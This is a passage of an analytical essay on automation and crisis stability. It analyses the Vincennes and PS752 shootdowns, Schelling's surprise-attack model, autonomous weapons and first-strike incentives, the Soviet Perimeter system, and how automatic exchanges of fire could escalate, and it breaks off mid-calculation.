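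Rogers had good reason to think an attack was more likely on the morning of 3 July than the monthly figures imply. On 18 April, when American and Iranian forces fought a larger battle in the same area, eleven Iranian F-4 fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas. Intelligence reports had also warned of an attack over the American holiday weekend. But one earlier battle is too little evidence to say how much more likely an attack was.

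### What Aegis displayed and what the crew reported

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and weapons and can track many aircraft at once. According to the ship's data tapes, Aegis did not identify the airliner as an attacking fighter. Many accounts still blame the system for the disaster, including an essay in The Forge that states it made this error.

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported by the crew |
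|---|---|---|
| Altitude just before firing | about 12,000 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | about 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Type of aircraft | none, because Aegis could not identify types | F-14 |

A transponder answers a radar's query with a code. Both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II, and the crew associated code 1100 with Iranian F-14s. The operator probably saw that code. His readout picked up replies from a particular distance, which he had to adjust by hand as the aircraft moved. He left the distance set near the airport for almost 90 seconds, so the code may have come from a military aircraft parked there, with the weather carrying radio signals unusually far.

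The reports of a descent are harder to explain. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit existing beliefs. Alternatively, an operator may have called out the falling distance and others heard it as altitude. Three more crew members supported the report of a descent, but investigators could not tell whether they had reached that view independently. If they were repeating a colleague, their reports added no evidence.

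The officer advising Rogers on air threats could have checked the altitude on his console. He later explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had worked with and trusted. This is almost the reverse of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for errors.

The equipment was still partly to blame. The large screens that Rogers relied on could not show altitude as it changed, and the transponder readout made the operator's mistake easy to make. The airliner's track number also changed. Aegis first assigned it 4474, then switched to the number another ship had given it, 4131. A few minutes later, data from a British warship assigned 4474 to a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, and one operator on the Vincennes briefly called up that track. The inquiry ruled out a mix-up of the two tracks on the data link, but someone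 could still have asked for the old number.

Part of the confusion about Aegis began with the first official statements. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially said the aircraft had been diving outside its usual air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the inquiry's leaked findings blamed the operators, not Aegis.

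Senior officers disagreed about whether the errors had mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it. He argued that an attacker could also use a civilian code or fly in an air corridor, and that even without the F-14 label Rogers would have had to treat the contact as possibly hostile. At 20 miles, Rogers already believed an F-14 was approaching and ignoring warnings, and he held his fire. By the time he turned the key, the aircraft was much closer and he had also heard it was descending, so it is impossible to say which change led him to fire.

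If Crowe was right, better information would not have saved the airliner, because the crew had no realistic way to show that it was harmless. Crowe wrote that Rogers was entitled to suspect the contact "until proved otherwise" and that the proof never came. But the captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, decided that the aircraft was no threat, and two of his crew recalled identifying it as a commercial flight. His decision was easier, though, because the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

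The Vincennes inquiry found no negligence or culpable conduct. A memo in the US Department of Defense file shows that the Secretary of Defense also directed the withdrawal of an administrative censure. Other officers would have seen that no one on the Vincennes was formally punished for wrongly firing, although holding fire had ended careers on the Stark.

### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, an Iranian air defence crew near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran's civil aviation authority traced the disaster to the crew's failure to realign its launcher after moving it a short distance at 04:54, which made the system show aircraft in the wrong direction. Four flights left the airport safely between 05:00 and 05:39, according to FlightGlobal.

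Flight 752 took off at 06:12. It seemed to the missile crew to be approaching from the southwest, although it had come from the airport to the southeast. Within 30 seconds of detecting it, the crew tried to notify the coordination centre, which had cleared the flight for take-off about four minutes earlier. Janes reports that the centre never received the message. The operator fired at 06:14:41 without an answer. OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752 Iran military shot down plane after chain of errors* explains that Iran's rules forbade this, because a crew that could not reach the centre had to hold fire unless ordered to shoot. The crew launched two missiles in all, according to AeroInside's *UIA B738 at Tehran on Jan 8th 2020, lost height after departure*.

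Iran was investigating its own forces, and Canadian government investigators challenged parts of its account. *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* agrees that the crew probably misaligned the launcher, by about 105 degrees, and mistook the airliner for a hostile target. But it concludes that the crew probably had six hours to notice the misalignment, not the 80 minutes that Iran's account implies. A longer misalignment puts more responsibility on the people supervising the launcher. *Command and Control Failures* calls Iran's account of the launcher's move unsubstantiated and asks why the operator's superiors did not spot the error and order him to stand down.

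The misalignment distorted the crew's estimate of p by hiding the best evidence that the aircraft was harmless, which was that it had just left a civilian airport. The rule about lost communications was meant for exactly this situation. It reflected a decision, made in advance, that wrongly firing was a worse mistake than wrongly holding fire when a crew could not check, but the operator acted on the opposite judgement.

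### Would a machine have decided better?

On the Vincennes, the computer had the airliner's correct altitude, speed and transponder code, but crew members gave Captain Rogers wrong ones. The inquiry concluded that he might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. Stress from the gun battle and trust in a colleague would not have affected the software's output. One automatic rule loaded that day labelled aircraft as assumed enemies only if they flew above 55,000 feet at 1,150 knots or more, and the airliner was far below both limits. On the Stark, a program could have raised an alarm as soon as the Mirage turned toward the ship.

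Accurate data would not have been enough, however. According to the inquiry, an Iranian F-14 on patrol flies at 350 to 400 knots, and a climbing Airbus at 350 to 370. A rule to fire only at aircraft flying faster than this would have spared the airliner, but it would also have ignored a real F-14 at patrol speed. If programmers had instead told the system to fire at any aircraft from Iran that ignored warnings and came within ten miles, it would have shot down flight 655 even with every reading correct. The flight ran twice a week, so the system could also have shot it down on another day.

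Flight 752 supports both sides of the argument. An automatic launcher with the same misalignment would have had the same false reading, and possibly no data to contradict it. But if its software had required an order before every launch, it would not have fired when the message failed to get through. The result would have depended on what its designers had programmed it to do when communications fail.

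People do not reliably catch such errors. The Forge argues that the mistakes supervisors fail to notice matter more than a machine's overall error rate, because people watching a reliable system become less alert and trust it too much. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries misidentified friendly aircraft and shot them down. A person in charge may also override correct data, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

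The case for letting a machine decide is therefore strongest when a wrong shot would do little harm. An object flying just above the waves toward a ship at 300 m/s is very unlikely to have anyone aboard, so F is small and a gun can reasonably fire on weak evidence. An automatic gun might have saved lives on the Stark, although the crew never turned the ship to give its weapons a clear field of fire and the gun had an intermittent fault. An aircraft at 12,000 feet may be carrying 290 people. A program would need to tell an attacker from an airliner much more reliably before that shot would be justified, and in 1988 Aegis could not even tell one type of aircraft from another.

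## Judging whether speed rewards striking first

A captain trying to identify a contact has seconds to decide and usually one ship to protect. A government that fears an attack may have hours or days, but it can lose a whole fleet or air force. Its rival may also be considering whether to shoot first, unlike the pilot of the airliner that Captain Rogers of the Vincennes faced. Each side may then attack only because it expects the other to.

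### Schelling's threshold

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who turned to nuclear strategy, studied this problem for the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the US Air Force. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents could reason their way into a war that neither wanted. The paper became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, and a later printing (Schelling, 1980) gives the full argument. The argument begins with a homeowner who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be content for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think the homeowner is about to shoot, and the homeowner may realise this, so each has a reason to shoot in self-defence.

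A simple version of the model gives a government a threshold for attacking. Let q be its estimate of the chance that the rival is about to attack. Let P be the value it puts on peace, F the value of striking first (no longer the cost of a wrong shot) and S the value of suffering the first strike. If the government strikes, it gets F. If it waits, it gets P when no attack comes and S when one does, which averages (1 − q) × P + q × S. Striking is better when F is larger than that average, or:

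strike when q > (P − F) ÷ (P − S)

Suppose peace is worth 100, striking first 60 and being struck first 40. A government should then strike first only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 40 ÷ 60, or 67 percent, so it should still wait if it thinks an attack is slightly more likely than not. Now suppose both sides buy weapons fast enough to make the first blow decisive, which raises the value of striking first to 80 and lowers the value of being struck first to 10. The threshold falls to 20 ÷ 90, or 22 percent. Both governments still prefer peace to striking first, but each now has reason to strike if it puts the chance of attack above that threshold, even if it thinks the other side will probably do nothing.

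This is the captain's rule on a larger scale. P − F is the loss from attacking a rival that was not going to attack, and F − S is the loss from waiting for one that was. The two losses add up to P − S.

The table adds the case in which only one side has the fast weapons.

| Who has fast weapons | Striking first (F) | Suffering the first strike (S) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 60 | 40 | 67% |
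| Both sides | 80 | 10 | 22% |
| One side: its own threshold | 80 | 40 | 33% |
| One side: its rival's threshold | 60 | 10 | 44% |

When one side buys autonomous weapons, the threshold for striking first falls for both sides, because the rival now has more to lose by waiting. Altmann and Sauer think the escalation mechanisms they describe would not operate against an adversary without autonomous weapons. This is plausible if the adversary has little to strike with, but a rival with ordinary missiles can still decide to use them early.

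These values are invented, and the formula leaves out two things that could change the answer a lot. First, it assumes that a government that attacks always strikes before its rival. If the rival's missiles are already leaving their launchers, the two attacks cross, and the result is worse than F but better than S. If crossed attacks are worth 50 with slow weapons and 45 with fast ones, the thresholds rise from 67 to 80 percent and from 22 to 36 percent. Second, peace may be worth less than 100 in the middle of a crisis. A government that expects to lose a province in negotiations might value peace at 85, which lowers its threshold with fast weapons to about 7 percent in the simple formula. If F exceeds P, the government has reason to attack whatever it thinks the rival will do.

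### How one side's fear raises the other's

Schelling found that small fears of attack do not multiply between two rational and fully informed players. He had suspected that they would, as each side worried about the other's worry. He gave each side a known chance of attacking without good reason, whether through irrationality, a misjudgement or an accidental launch. In his example, a side has reason to strike first only if the other's chance is above 50 percent. If each side's chance is 20 percent, neither has reason to strike and both know it, so the fear does not grow. If one side's chance is 80 percent, the other has reason to strike first. The side with the 80 percent chance can work this out, so it attacks as well, and war is certain.

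A lower threshold for striking first has a greater effect because real governments do not know each other's estimates of the chance of attack. Suppose country A does not know how likely country B thinks it is that A will attack, and considers every estimate from 0 to 80 percent equally likely. If B's threshold is 67 percent, B would strike only if its estimate were in the top sixth of that range, so A puts the chance of an attack by B at about 17 percent. If fast weapons lower B's threshold to 22 percent, that chance rises to about 72 percent. A would then have reason to strike even if its own threshold were still 67 percent, although B is no more hostile or frightened than before.

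Schelling also found that fear can multiply through warning systems. Operators can miss a real attack or react to a false one, just as a ship's crew can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane, and guarding against one error makes the other more likely. A frightened government tells its operators to act on weaker evidence. This makes a mistaken attack more likely, which frightens the rival into doing the same.

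Whether this process levels off depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each has a 2 percent chance of attacking by mistake when calm, and adds half of whatever chance it sees in the other. Each side's chance rises from 2 to 3 to 3.5 percent and levels off at 4. If each adds nine tenths instead, it levels off at 20 percent, just below the 22 percent threshold. With the same reaction but a starting chance of 2.5 percent, it would cross the threshold and reach 25 percent. If each adds more than the whole of the other's chance, it never levels off. Schelling uses calculus to state the general condition for levelling off, which is that the product of the two sides' rates of reaction must be less than 1.

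He concluded from this model that if the two sides were equally likely to attack deliberately and had to have identical warning systems, they would do best to have none. But the model assumes that every false alarm leads to an attack, whereas a real government can check an alarm first. Fast weapons leave less time for checking, which brings real warning systems closer to the ones in the model.

The Soviet Union came close to building a feedback loop of this kind. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes VRYAN, a KGB computer program that compared Soviet and American strength. It was supposed to notify Soviet leaders when only a pre-emptive nuclear strike could prevent decisive American superiority. Intelligence officers tended to supply data that fitted what the leaders already feared, and the program's results then reinforced the fear. In 1983 Moscow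 allegedly raised the readiness of some forces because it suspected that a NATO exercise, Able Archer, was cover for an attack. VRYAN controlled no weapons, so it could affect events only by changing what leaders believed about q.

### Why autonomy might lower the threshold

According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, focuses on two possible effects of autonomous weapons, faster operations and less human control over choices in battle. In the formula, greater speed can change F and S. Reduced control can change q, because a rival has to allow for attacks that no leader ordered.

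Pressure to strike early is greatest when a force is powerful once launched but easy to destroy beforehand. During the Cold War, missiles with several warheads had this problem. An enemy could destroy all ten warheads on a missile with one or two of its own. Small drones could bring the problem back because, as Altmann and Sauer point out, the drones have little power on board and may need a larger "mothership" to carry them close to the target. One missile could then destroy a hundred drones before any of them took off. The mothership's owner would know this and so feel pressure to strike early.

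Swarms of cheap drones could also make a first strike more effective. Suppose a gun needs 5 seconds to shoot down each drone and has 60 seconds before they arrive, so it can stop 12. If 20 drones arrive together, 8 get through, but if they arrive in two groups of 10 and the gun has 60 seconds for each group, none do. The side that strikes first can choose the moment and send all its drones at once. If that strike destroys half of the other side's drones, the other side may not have enough left to get any through.

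The drones might do only limited damage. Altmann and Sauer expect small ones to carry a few hundred grams at most, which could wreck an antenna, a sensor or an air intake, or kill a political leader. A swarm of them might be most useful for blinding a defence just before larger missiles arrived. Altmann and Sauer accept that an attacker might have little confidence in destroying a nuclear force this way, but think the mere possibility would make nuclear rivals more nervous.

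They add that unmanned attacks put fewer of the attacker's soldiers at risk and may cost less, which makes starting a fight politically easier. They consider none of these points new on its own, and they say that low cost alone does not make a weapon more likely to be used. But they argue that low casualties, low cost and swarms that are hard to stop would together give a strong incentive to attack first.

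Leaders may also fear losing before they have had time to think. *Risky Business*, an article from NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear risks, reports Horowitz's warning that fighting at machine speed can bring quicker defeat as well as victory. He thought this fear could lead nuclear-armed governments to automate their ability to strike first. Horowitz and colleagues say governments might also put nuclear forces on higher alert, give field commanders authority to launch, or adopt a doctrine of pre-emption.

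Giving commanders the authority to launch in advance protects a force against the loss of its leaders, but it adds to the rival's fear. Suppose each commander has a 1 percent chance of launching wrongly during a crisis. If commanders act independently, the chance that at least one launches wrongly is 9.6 percent with ten commanders and 26 percent with thirty. The second figure is above the rival's 22 percent threshold, so the rival would have reason to attack even if it were sure the government itself wanted peace.

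### Why autonomy might raise it

Fast defences can instead reduce the incentive to strike first. Suppose that both sides have fast weapons and one of them adds a defence that stops most incoming missiles. Its S rises from 10 to 50 and its rival's F falls from 80 to 60. The threshold rises from 22 to 40 percent for the defended side and from 22 to 44 percent for its rival. The rival benefits too, because it has less reason to fear a pre-emptive strike.

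But some defences are more useful to an attacker. A shield that a full attack would overwhelm might still stop the few missiles that a badly damaged rival could fire back. If it raises its owner's F to 90 and leaves S at 10, the threshold drops to 11 percent. This was one reason missile defence worried Cold War strategists. A gun that protects only its own ship helps an attacker much less than a shield over a whole country.

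Machines can also wait for the enemy to shoot. Altmann and Sauer report that some supporters of autonomous weapons argue that a machine could delay returning fire because it has no instinct for self-preservation. If an unmanned patrol boat does a warship's job and losing it is half as bad as a wrong shot, instead of 20 times as bad, the captain's threshold for firing rises from 4.8 to 67 percent. However, the owner has to programme the boat to use the higher threshold, and the argument is weaker for an expensive machine that the fleet cannot fight without.

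Automation can give leaders more time as well as less. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that software that recognises a missile launch sooner would leave more time for careful thought. Suppose missiles are 15 minutes away, confirming the attack takes 5 minutes and sending launch orders takes 4. The leader has 6 minutes to decide. If automation cuts those steps to 2 minutes and 1 minute, the leader has 12. The extra time helps only if the leader uses it to check the warning and the faster system does not produce more false alarms.

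Something similar happened after the Cold War, when the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime. Horowitz and colleagues think leaders accepted this partly because computers could reportedly restore the wartime targets in about 10 seconds. But Russian missiles would reportedly return to those targets automatically if someone launched them without a flight plan, so an accidental launch could still hit the United States.

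The fear of a disarming strike may also be exaggerated. To disarm a rival, an attacker has to destroy nearly all of its nuclear weapons before any can be fired. If the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 20 mobile launchers, and the chances are independent, it has only a 36 percent chance of destroying them all. Horowitz and colleagues question an argument by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that relies partly on satellites passing over the roads every 24 minutes. A launcher moving at 50 km/h can travel 20 km between passes. Drones could watch during those gaps, but the launcher's crew would use decoys and cover, and a weapon would still have to reach the launcher.

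Submarines are even harder to target. An attacker has to detect something, identify it as a missile submarine, locate it precisely and track it until a weapon arrives, which can take hours or days. It would have to do this for every submarine at nearly the same time. Cheap underwater drones have short-range sensors and limited batteries, and radio works badly under water.

These are good reasons to doubt that autonomy will soon make nuclear disarming strikes practical. They apply less to a country with three airfields and a dozen warships, since an attacker can easily locate the airfields. A leader who wrongly believes that the nuclear force is vulnerable may also put it on higher alert or delegate launch authority, and the rival has to deal with those measures even though the belief was wrong.

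### What a secure second strike changes

Horowitz reconciles the two sets of arguments by asking how confident a country is in its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate effectively after an attack. A country sure that enough of its weapons would survive has little to gain from a faster but less reliable system. One that expects to lose its weapons or its leaders in the first minutes may accept more risk of error for speed. He therefore expects confident nuclear powers to keep people in charge of warning and launch, and insecure ones to be more tempted by automation.

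The formula gives the same result for the decision to attack. If both sides can retaliate after any attack, striking first is almost as disastrous as being struck. With P at 100, F at 5 and S at 0, the threshold is 95 percent. If one side's weapons become vulnerable enough to raise its rival's F to 70, the rival's threshold drops to 30 percent. The side with the vulnerable weapons can foresee this, which gives it its own reason to use them early.

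Some evidence is consistent with this. Horowitz notes that senior American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about putting AI at the core of the nuclear system, and that the United States promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to decisions on nuclear use. China has been less confident than the United States in its ability to detect a sudden attack. Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials worry more about missing an attack than about a false alarm, the reverse of the American priority. They also report that China is investing heavily in AI to help its forces recognise and respond to an attack.

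Russia is harder to fit into the theory. It has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, including submarines and mobile missiles, yet it has pursued Poseidon, an unmanned nuclear torpedo. Horowitz suggests that Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker than America's, and Russian leaders have said that they fear American missile defences. Both explanations are reasonable, but if a country's interest in risky automation counts as evidence that it lacks confidence, no case could contradict the theory. A proper test would measure confidence separately, for example by how often a country sends its missile submarines to sea. Horowitz says there is too little evidence so far for even a weak empirical claim.

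He also expects the danger to change over time. People tend to overrate a new technology, and after some failures they may trust it too little before their expectations come to match its performance. A government decides based on what it believes F to be, so an untested swarm with a good reputation could be more destabilising than a proven one with known faults.

Horowitz's theory is about nuclear powers, but a similar question applies to conventional forces: how much of the force could still fight after the enemy's best first strike? The effect of cheap drones therefore depends heavily on where their owner keeps them. A hundred drones on one mothership give an enemy a reason to attack early. If the owner spreads them over twenty trucks that keep moving, the enemy has to find and hit twenty targets, and the owner can risk waiting.

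### Why pre-emptive wars have been rare

Pre-emptive wars have been rare, which suggests that fear of attack does not easily lead to war. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three among the wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Even these had motives other than fear of an imminent attack. China, for example, also wanted to keep a friendly state on its border.

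In bargaining theory, pre-emptive war requires the advantage of striking first to exceed the costs of war, which is seldom the case, according to Game Theory 101's teaching page *Preemptive War*. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, each would win a war half the time, and war would cost each of them 15. Each expects to get 35 from fighting, so both prefer any deal that gives each side between 35 and 65. If striking first raises the chance of winning to 60 percent, each could expect 45 from an attack, and both would accept only deals that give each side between 45 and 55. At 70 percent, each would want at least 55, and no deal can give both sides that much.

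Reducing the losses from war has the same effect as increasing the first-strike advantage. If unmanned forces cut each side's losses from 15 to 5, a first strike that wins 60 percent of the time is worth 55 to each side, and again no deal is possible. Altmann and Sauer's points about casualties and cost could therefore matter even if the weapons were no better for surprise attacks. However, a country's losses also include the damage the enemy does to its cities and economy, which using unmanned weapons does not remove.

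Political costs have restrained governments too. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israeli leaders knew that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. Prime Minister Golda Meir rejected a pre-emptive air strike, largely because Israel would need American help and might not get it after firing first. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper in the Pentagon's files, suggests that the United States did not exploit its early nuclear monopoly probably mainly because of a strong moral aversion to starting wars. Using the monopoly that way would have meant preventive war, but the same aversion should also make leaders hesitate to pre-empt. Autonomous weapons do little to weaken this restraint, since other governments will still want to know who attacked first.

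Reiter's record is only partly reassuring. He counted wars, not crises, so pre-emption could be rare either because leaders resist the temptation or because they have seldom faced a strong one. The early Cold War suggests that they can resist. In the 1950s both superpowers kept bombers on airfields that a surprise attack could have devastated, and neither attacked. But this is only one rivalry, and each side had reason to fear that some of the other's bombers would survive.

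Reiter's count also leaves out first shots that did not lead to war, as might happen if a ship's captain destroyed a launcher ashore before it could fire. Fast weapons put far more pressure on a captain than on a cabinet. Israel's cabinet, for example, argued for about three weeks before it attacked in 1967. The count is therefore good evidence that faster weapons alone will rarely make a government start a war, but much weaker evidence about local commanders, especially if their government has already given them authority to strike. The danger can still be large even if pre-emptive wars are rare, since one of Reiter's three cases is the First World War.

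### Automatic retaliation instead of an early strike

A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike can try to ensure that its forces will retaliate without them. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter for this purpose. Some former Soviet officials said that it never entered service, while others said it did. According to the accounts that Horowitz and colleagues collected, it was supposed to work like this:

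1. Leaders would switch the system on in a crisis.
2. Sensors for light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure would look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they detected one, the system would check whether it could still communicate with the General Staff, the military high command.
4. If no order to halt arrived within a set time, somewhere between about 15 minutes and an hour, the system would pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker.
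5. The officers could then launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to missiles in their silos.

In most accounts, the system often called a "dead hand" would have replaced the leaders' authorisation, but officers in the bunker would still have made the final decision to launch.

The Soviet Union did not tell the United States about Perimeter, which seems odd because knowing about it could have discouraged an American attack. Former Soviet officers explained that the system was meant to influence their own leaders. A leader who received an uncertain warning might feel forced to launch at once or lose the chance. With Perimeter switched on, the leader could wait to see whether anything exploded, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the first explosion was in Moscow.

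In the best-known false alarm of the period, in 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a malfunction. A government that launches on warning, before the enemy's missiles arrive, depends on someone like Petrov to catch such errors. Perimeter would not have reacted to the satellites, because it waited for explosions. For a country worried about decapitation, it was arguably safer than launching on warning.

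However, other mistakes become more dangerous. A false sign of an explosion and a loss of contact with the General Staff are not independent events, so multiplying their probabilities would understate the risk of both happening together. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening during a crisis, multiplying would give one in a million. But an accidental explosion of a Soviet warhead near a command centre could cause both at once, and so could the unauthorised launch of a single enemy missile. The decision would then rest with a few duty officers who had little information and a system indicating that their leaders were probably dead. Leaders who had survived but lost communications could not stop them or negotiate an end to the war.

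Conventional forces could copy the idea by allowing launchers to fire at chosen targets after losing contact with headquarters. This would be riskier in one respect, because jamming and equipment failures often cut communications. The crew that shot down flight 752 had also failed to get a message through. Requiring a longer delay and physical evidence of an attack would reduce the danger but give an enemy more time to destroy the launchers.

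Secrecy is another problem because a rival cannot take account of a system it does not know about. Announcing the system might not help much either, because Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation is largely software, which is difficult to demonstrate convincingly to an adversary. An American president who had never heard of Perimeter, or did not believe in it, might have ordered a strike on the Soviet leadership, hoping to prevent retaliation, and triggered Perimeter by doing so.

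## Working out whether two automatic forces could set each other off

Perimeter was one country's plan for retaliation. If the weapons on both sides fire automatically, a fight could start and grow without either government deciding anything. The argument that such a flash war could happen has four steps: a sensor registers an attack that is not happening, a weapon fires in response, the other side's weapons detect the shot and fire back, and the exchange grows too fast for anyone to stop it.

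### From a false alarm to an exchange of fire

Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms of armed drones facing each other at close range during a severe crisis. Each swarm's software has a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack, and drones that hold back may be destroyed before they can fire. The signs could be false. A glint of sunlight could resemble a rocket's flame, an opposing drone could swerve without warning, or a sensor could malfunction.

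Such errors can be rare for each drone and still be likely in a long crisis. Suppose a drone wrongly detects an attack once per 10,000 hours of flight. Two swarms of 100 drones that stay in the air for ten days fly a total of 48,000 hours and would average about five false alarms.

The errors may also affect many weapons at once. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, written for the Washington think tank CNAS, that thousands of copies of a weapon can all make the same mistake in the same way, which thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do. A glint that fools one drone, for example, could also fool the twenty flying beside it.

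The first two steps have happened in war. On 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery from standby to ready, apparently without realising that it was in automatic mode, and it fired. Its missile hit an American F/A-18 fighter and killed the pilot. Nothing fired back at the Patriot, so the accident provides little evidence about the third step.

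Leys adds that a government may not know when its own weapons would fire first. He compares them to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's top Go player in 2017. In games against itself, AlphaGo used strategies that experts described as "from an alternate dimension". A weapon whose software learns in a similar way might fire a pre-emptive shot that its commanders never foresaw. Leys doubts that this uncertainty will fade with experience, because both sides will keep replacing their software. He also thinks an enemy could easily exploit a perfectly predictable weapon.

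This is a good reason to distrust a learning system that chooses its own tactics. It applies less to a gun such as the Phalanx, which fires according to preset criteria, or to a drone whose software prevents it from firing until something has hit the swarm. Even that drone could register a collision with a bird as a hit, so the rule makes a false first shot less likely but still possible.

A cautious government might still allow its drones to fire back automatically if it feared that a rival's drones would react faster. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Scharre describes this competition for speed but expects large battles between machines to be several decades away. He says a commander can tell a human crew to defend itself without starting a war and trust it to work out what that means, but he is not sure that software would understand the consequences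 in the same way.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Writers who warn of a flash war often cite the stock market crash of 6 May 2010 as evidence that automatic systems can set each other off. That day the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes. Scharre makes the comparison in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats it.

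In September 2010, staff from the two federal market regulators published their findings, which are listed in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). A large trader had used a program to sell futures contracts tied to an index of 500 American companies. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers can buy and sell within milliseconds, bought some of the contracts and then began reselling them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

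A rule like this can have a large effect. If traders passed the same 1,000 contracts among themselves ten times in a minute, the volume would be 10,000, and the program would try to sell 900 contracts in the next minute instead of 90. The high-frequency traders' computers were behaving much as they had on the previous days, and the trouble came from how the programs affected one another.

A five-second pause in trading helped to end the crash. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, testified that an automatic safeguard in the exchange's software triggered the pause. The safeguard belonged to the exchange, not to the "monitoring authorities" that Altmann and Sauer credit with setting up circuit breakers. The pause was too short for anyone to investigate, but it gave buyers a chance to return. When trading resumed, the price rose from about 1,056 to 1,097 points in three minutes.

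Outside researchers and other officials have since disputed parts of the regulators' explanation. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator said the trader's conduct had helped create the conditions for the crash. CNAS concludes that several causes probably combined, with automated trading at least making the fall worse.

The comparison with weapons holds in two ways. Rival armies, like rival traders, hide their software from each other, so neither can test how the two systems will behave together. And anyone who works out how a system responds can provoke it on purpose. If a third country knew which radar signal made a swarm open fire, it could send that signal during a crisis between two other countries.

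But no outside authority can halt two armies the way a stock market can halt trading. American exchanges now share a mechanism that stops trading on all of them after an extreme fall in prices, and a filing with the SEC, the stock market regulator, describes yearly tests in which participants confirm that their computers can process the halt. Two governments at war would have to agree to stop and then get the order to their own weapons. In one of Leys's scenarios, an American unmanned submarine sinks a Chinese cruiser after a ceasefire because its commanders have lost contact with it and can't tell it to stop.

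Markets also differ from armed forces in that a falling price eventually attracts buyers, who slow the fall, whereas incoming fire gives the other side no similar reason to hold back. Regulators have plenty of experience to learn from, while armies have nothing comparable. Exchanges halt trading in a handful of individual stocks on an average day, and made more than 1,000 such halts on one day in August 2015. The 2010 crash is therefore good evidence that automatic systems can make each other's behaviour worse, but it cannot show how likely this is with weapons.

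### Counting the replies

A simple model shows what an exchange of fire needs in order to grow. Let g be the average number of shots that each shot draws in reply. One accidental shot draws g replies, each of those draws another g, and so on. The expected total is:

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − g), if g is less than 1

Here g is the average number of shots fired in reply to each shot. If g is 0.8, one accidental shot leads to an average of 5 shots in all, and the exchange dies out. If g is above 1, each round is larger on average than the one before. If a round takes two seconds and a person needs a minute to understand what is happening and stop it, there is time for 30 rounds. With g at 1.2, the 30th round contains about 237 shots, bringing the total to about 1,420.

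The value of g depends on sensors and firing rules. A battery that locates the source of 60 percent of incoming shots, and fires two shots at each source it locates, has a g of 1.2. If it locates only 40 percent, g is 0.8. Better sensors could therefore turn an exchange that dies out into one that grows, even if the firing rules stay the same.

The two sides need not have the same g. As with the mutual fears in Schelling's model, growth depends on the product of their values. Altmann and Sauer give a harmless example from 2011, when two sellers' pricing programs raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million within weeks. If one program always charged 1 percent less than its rival and the other always charged 27 percent more, each pair of changes would multiply the price by 0.99 × 1.27, or about 1.26. A $100 book would cost more than $23 million after 54 pairs,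 even though one program always undercut the other. In the real case, one seller eventually intervened before anyone bought the book.

Because the two sides' response rates are multiplied together, one side can prevent runaway growth by itself. If country A's weapons fire two shots for each one they receive and country B's fire an average of 0.4, the product is 0.8. An accidental shot by A then leads to about seven shots in all. But B has to leave many shots unanswered until a person decides what to do, which may be hard to accept if the first shot was a real attack.

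An exchange can also die out when g is above 1, because any particular shot may draw no reply. Take two batteries that each locate 60 percent of shots and fire two in return. Let q be the chance that everything started by one shot eventually stops without anyone intervening. Either the shot draws no reply, which has a 40 percent chance, or it draws two replies and both of their chains have to stop:

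q = 0.4 + 0.6 × q²

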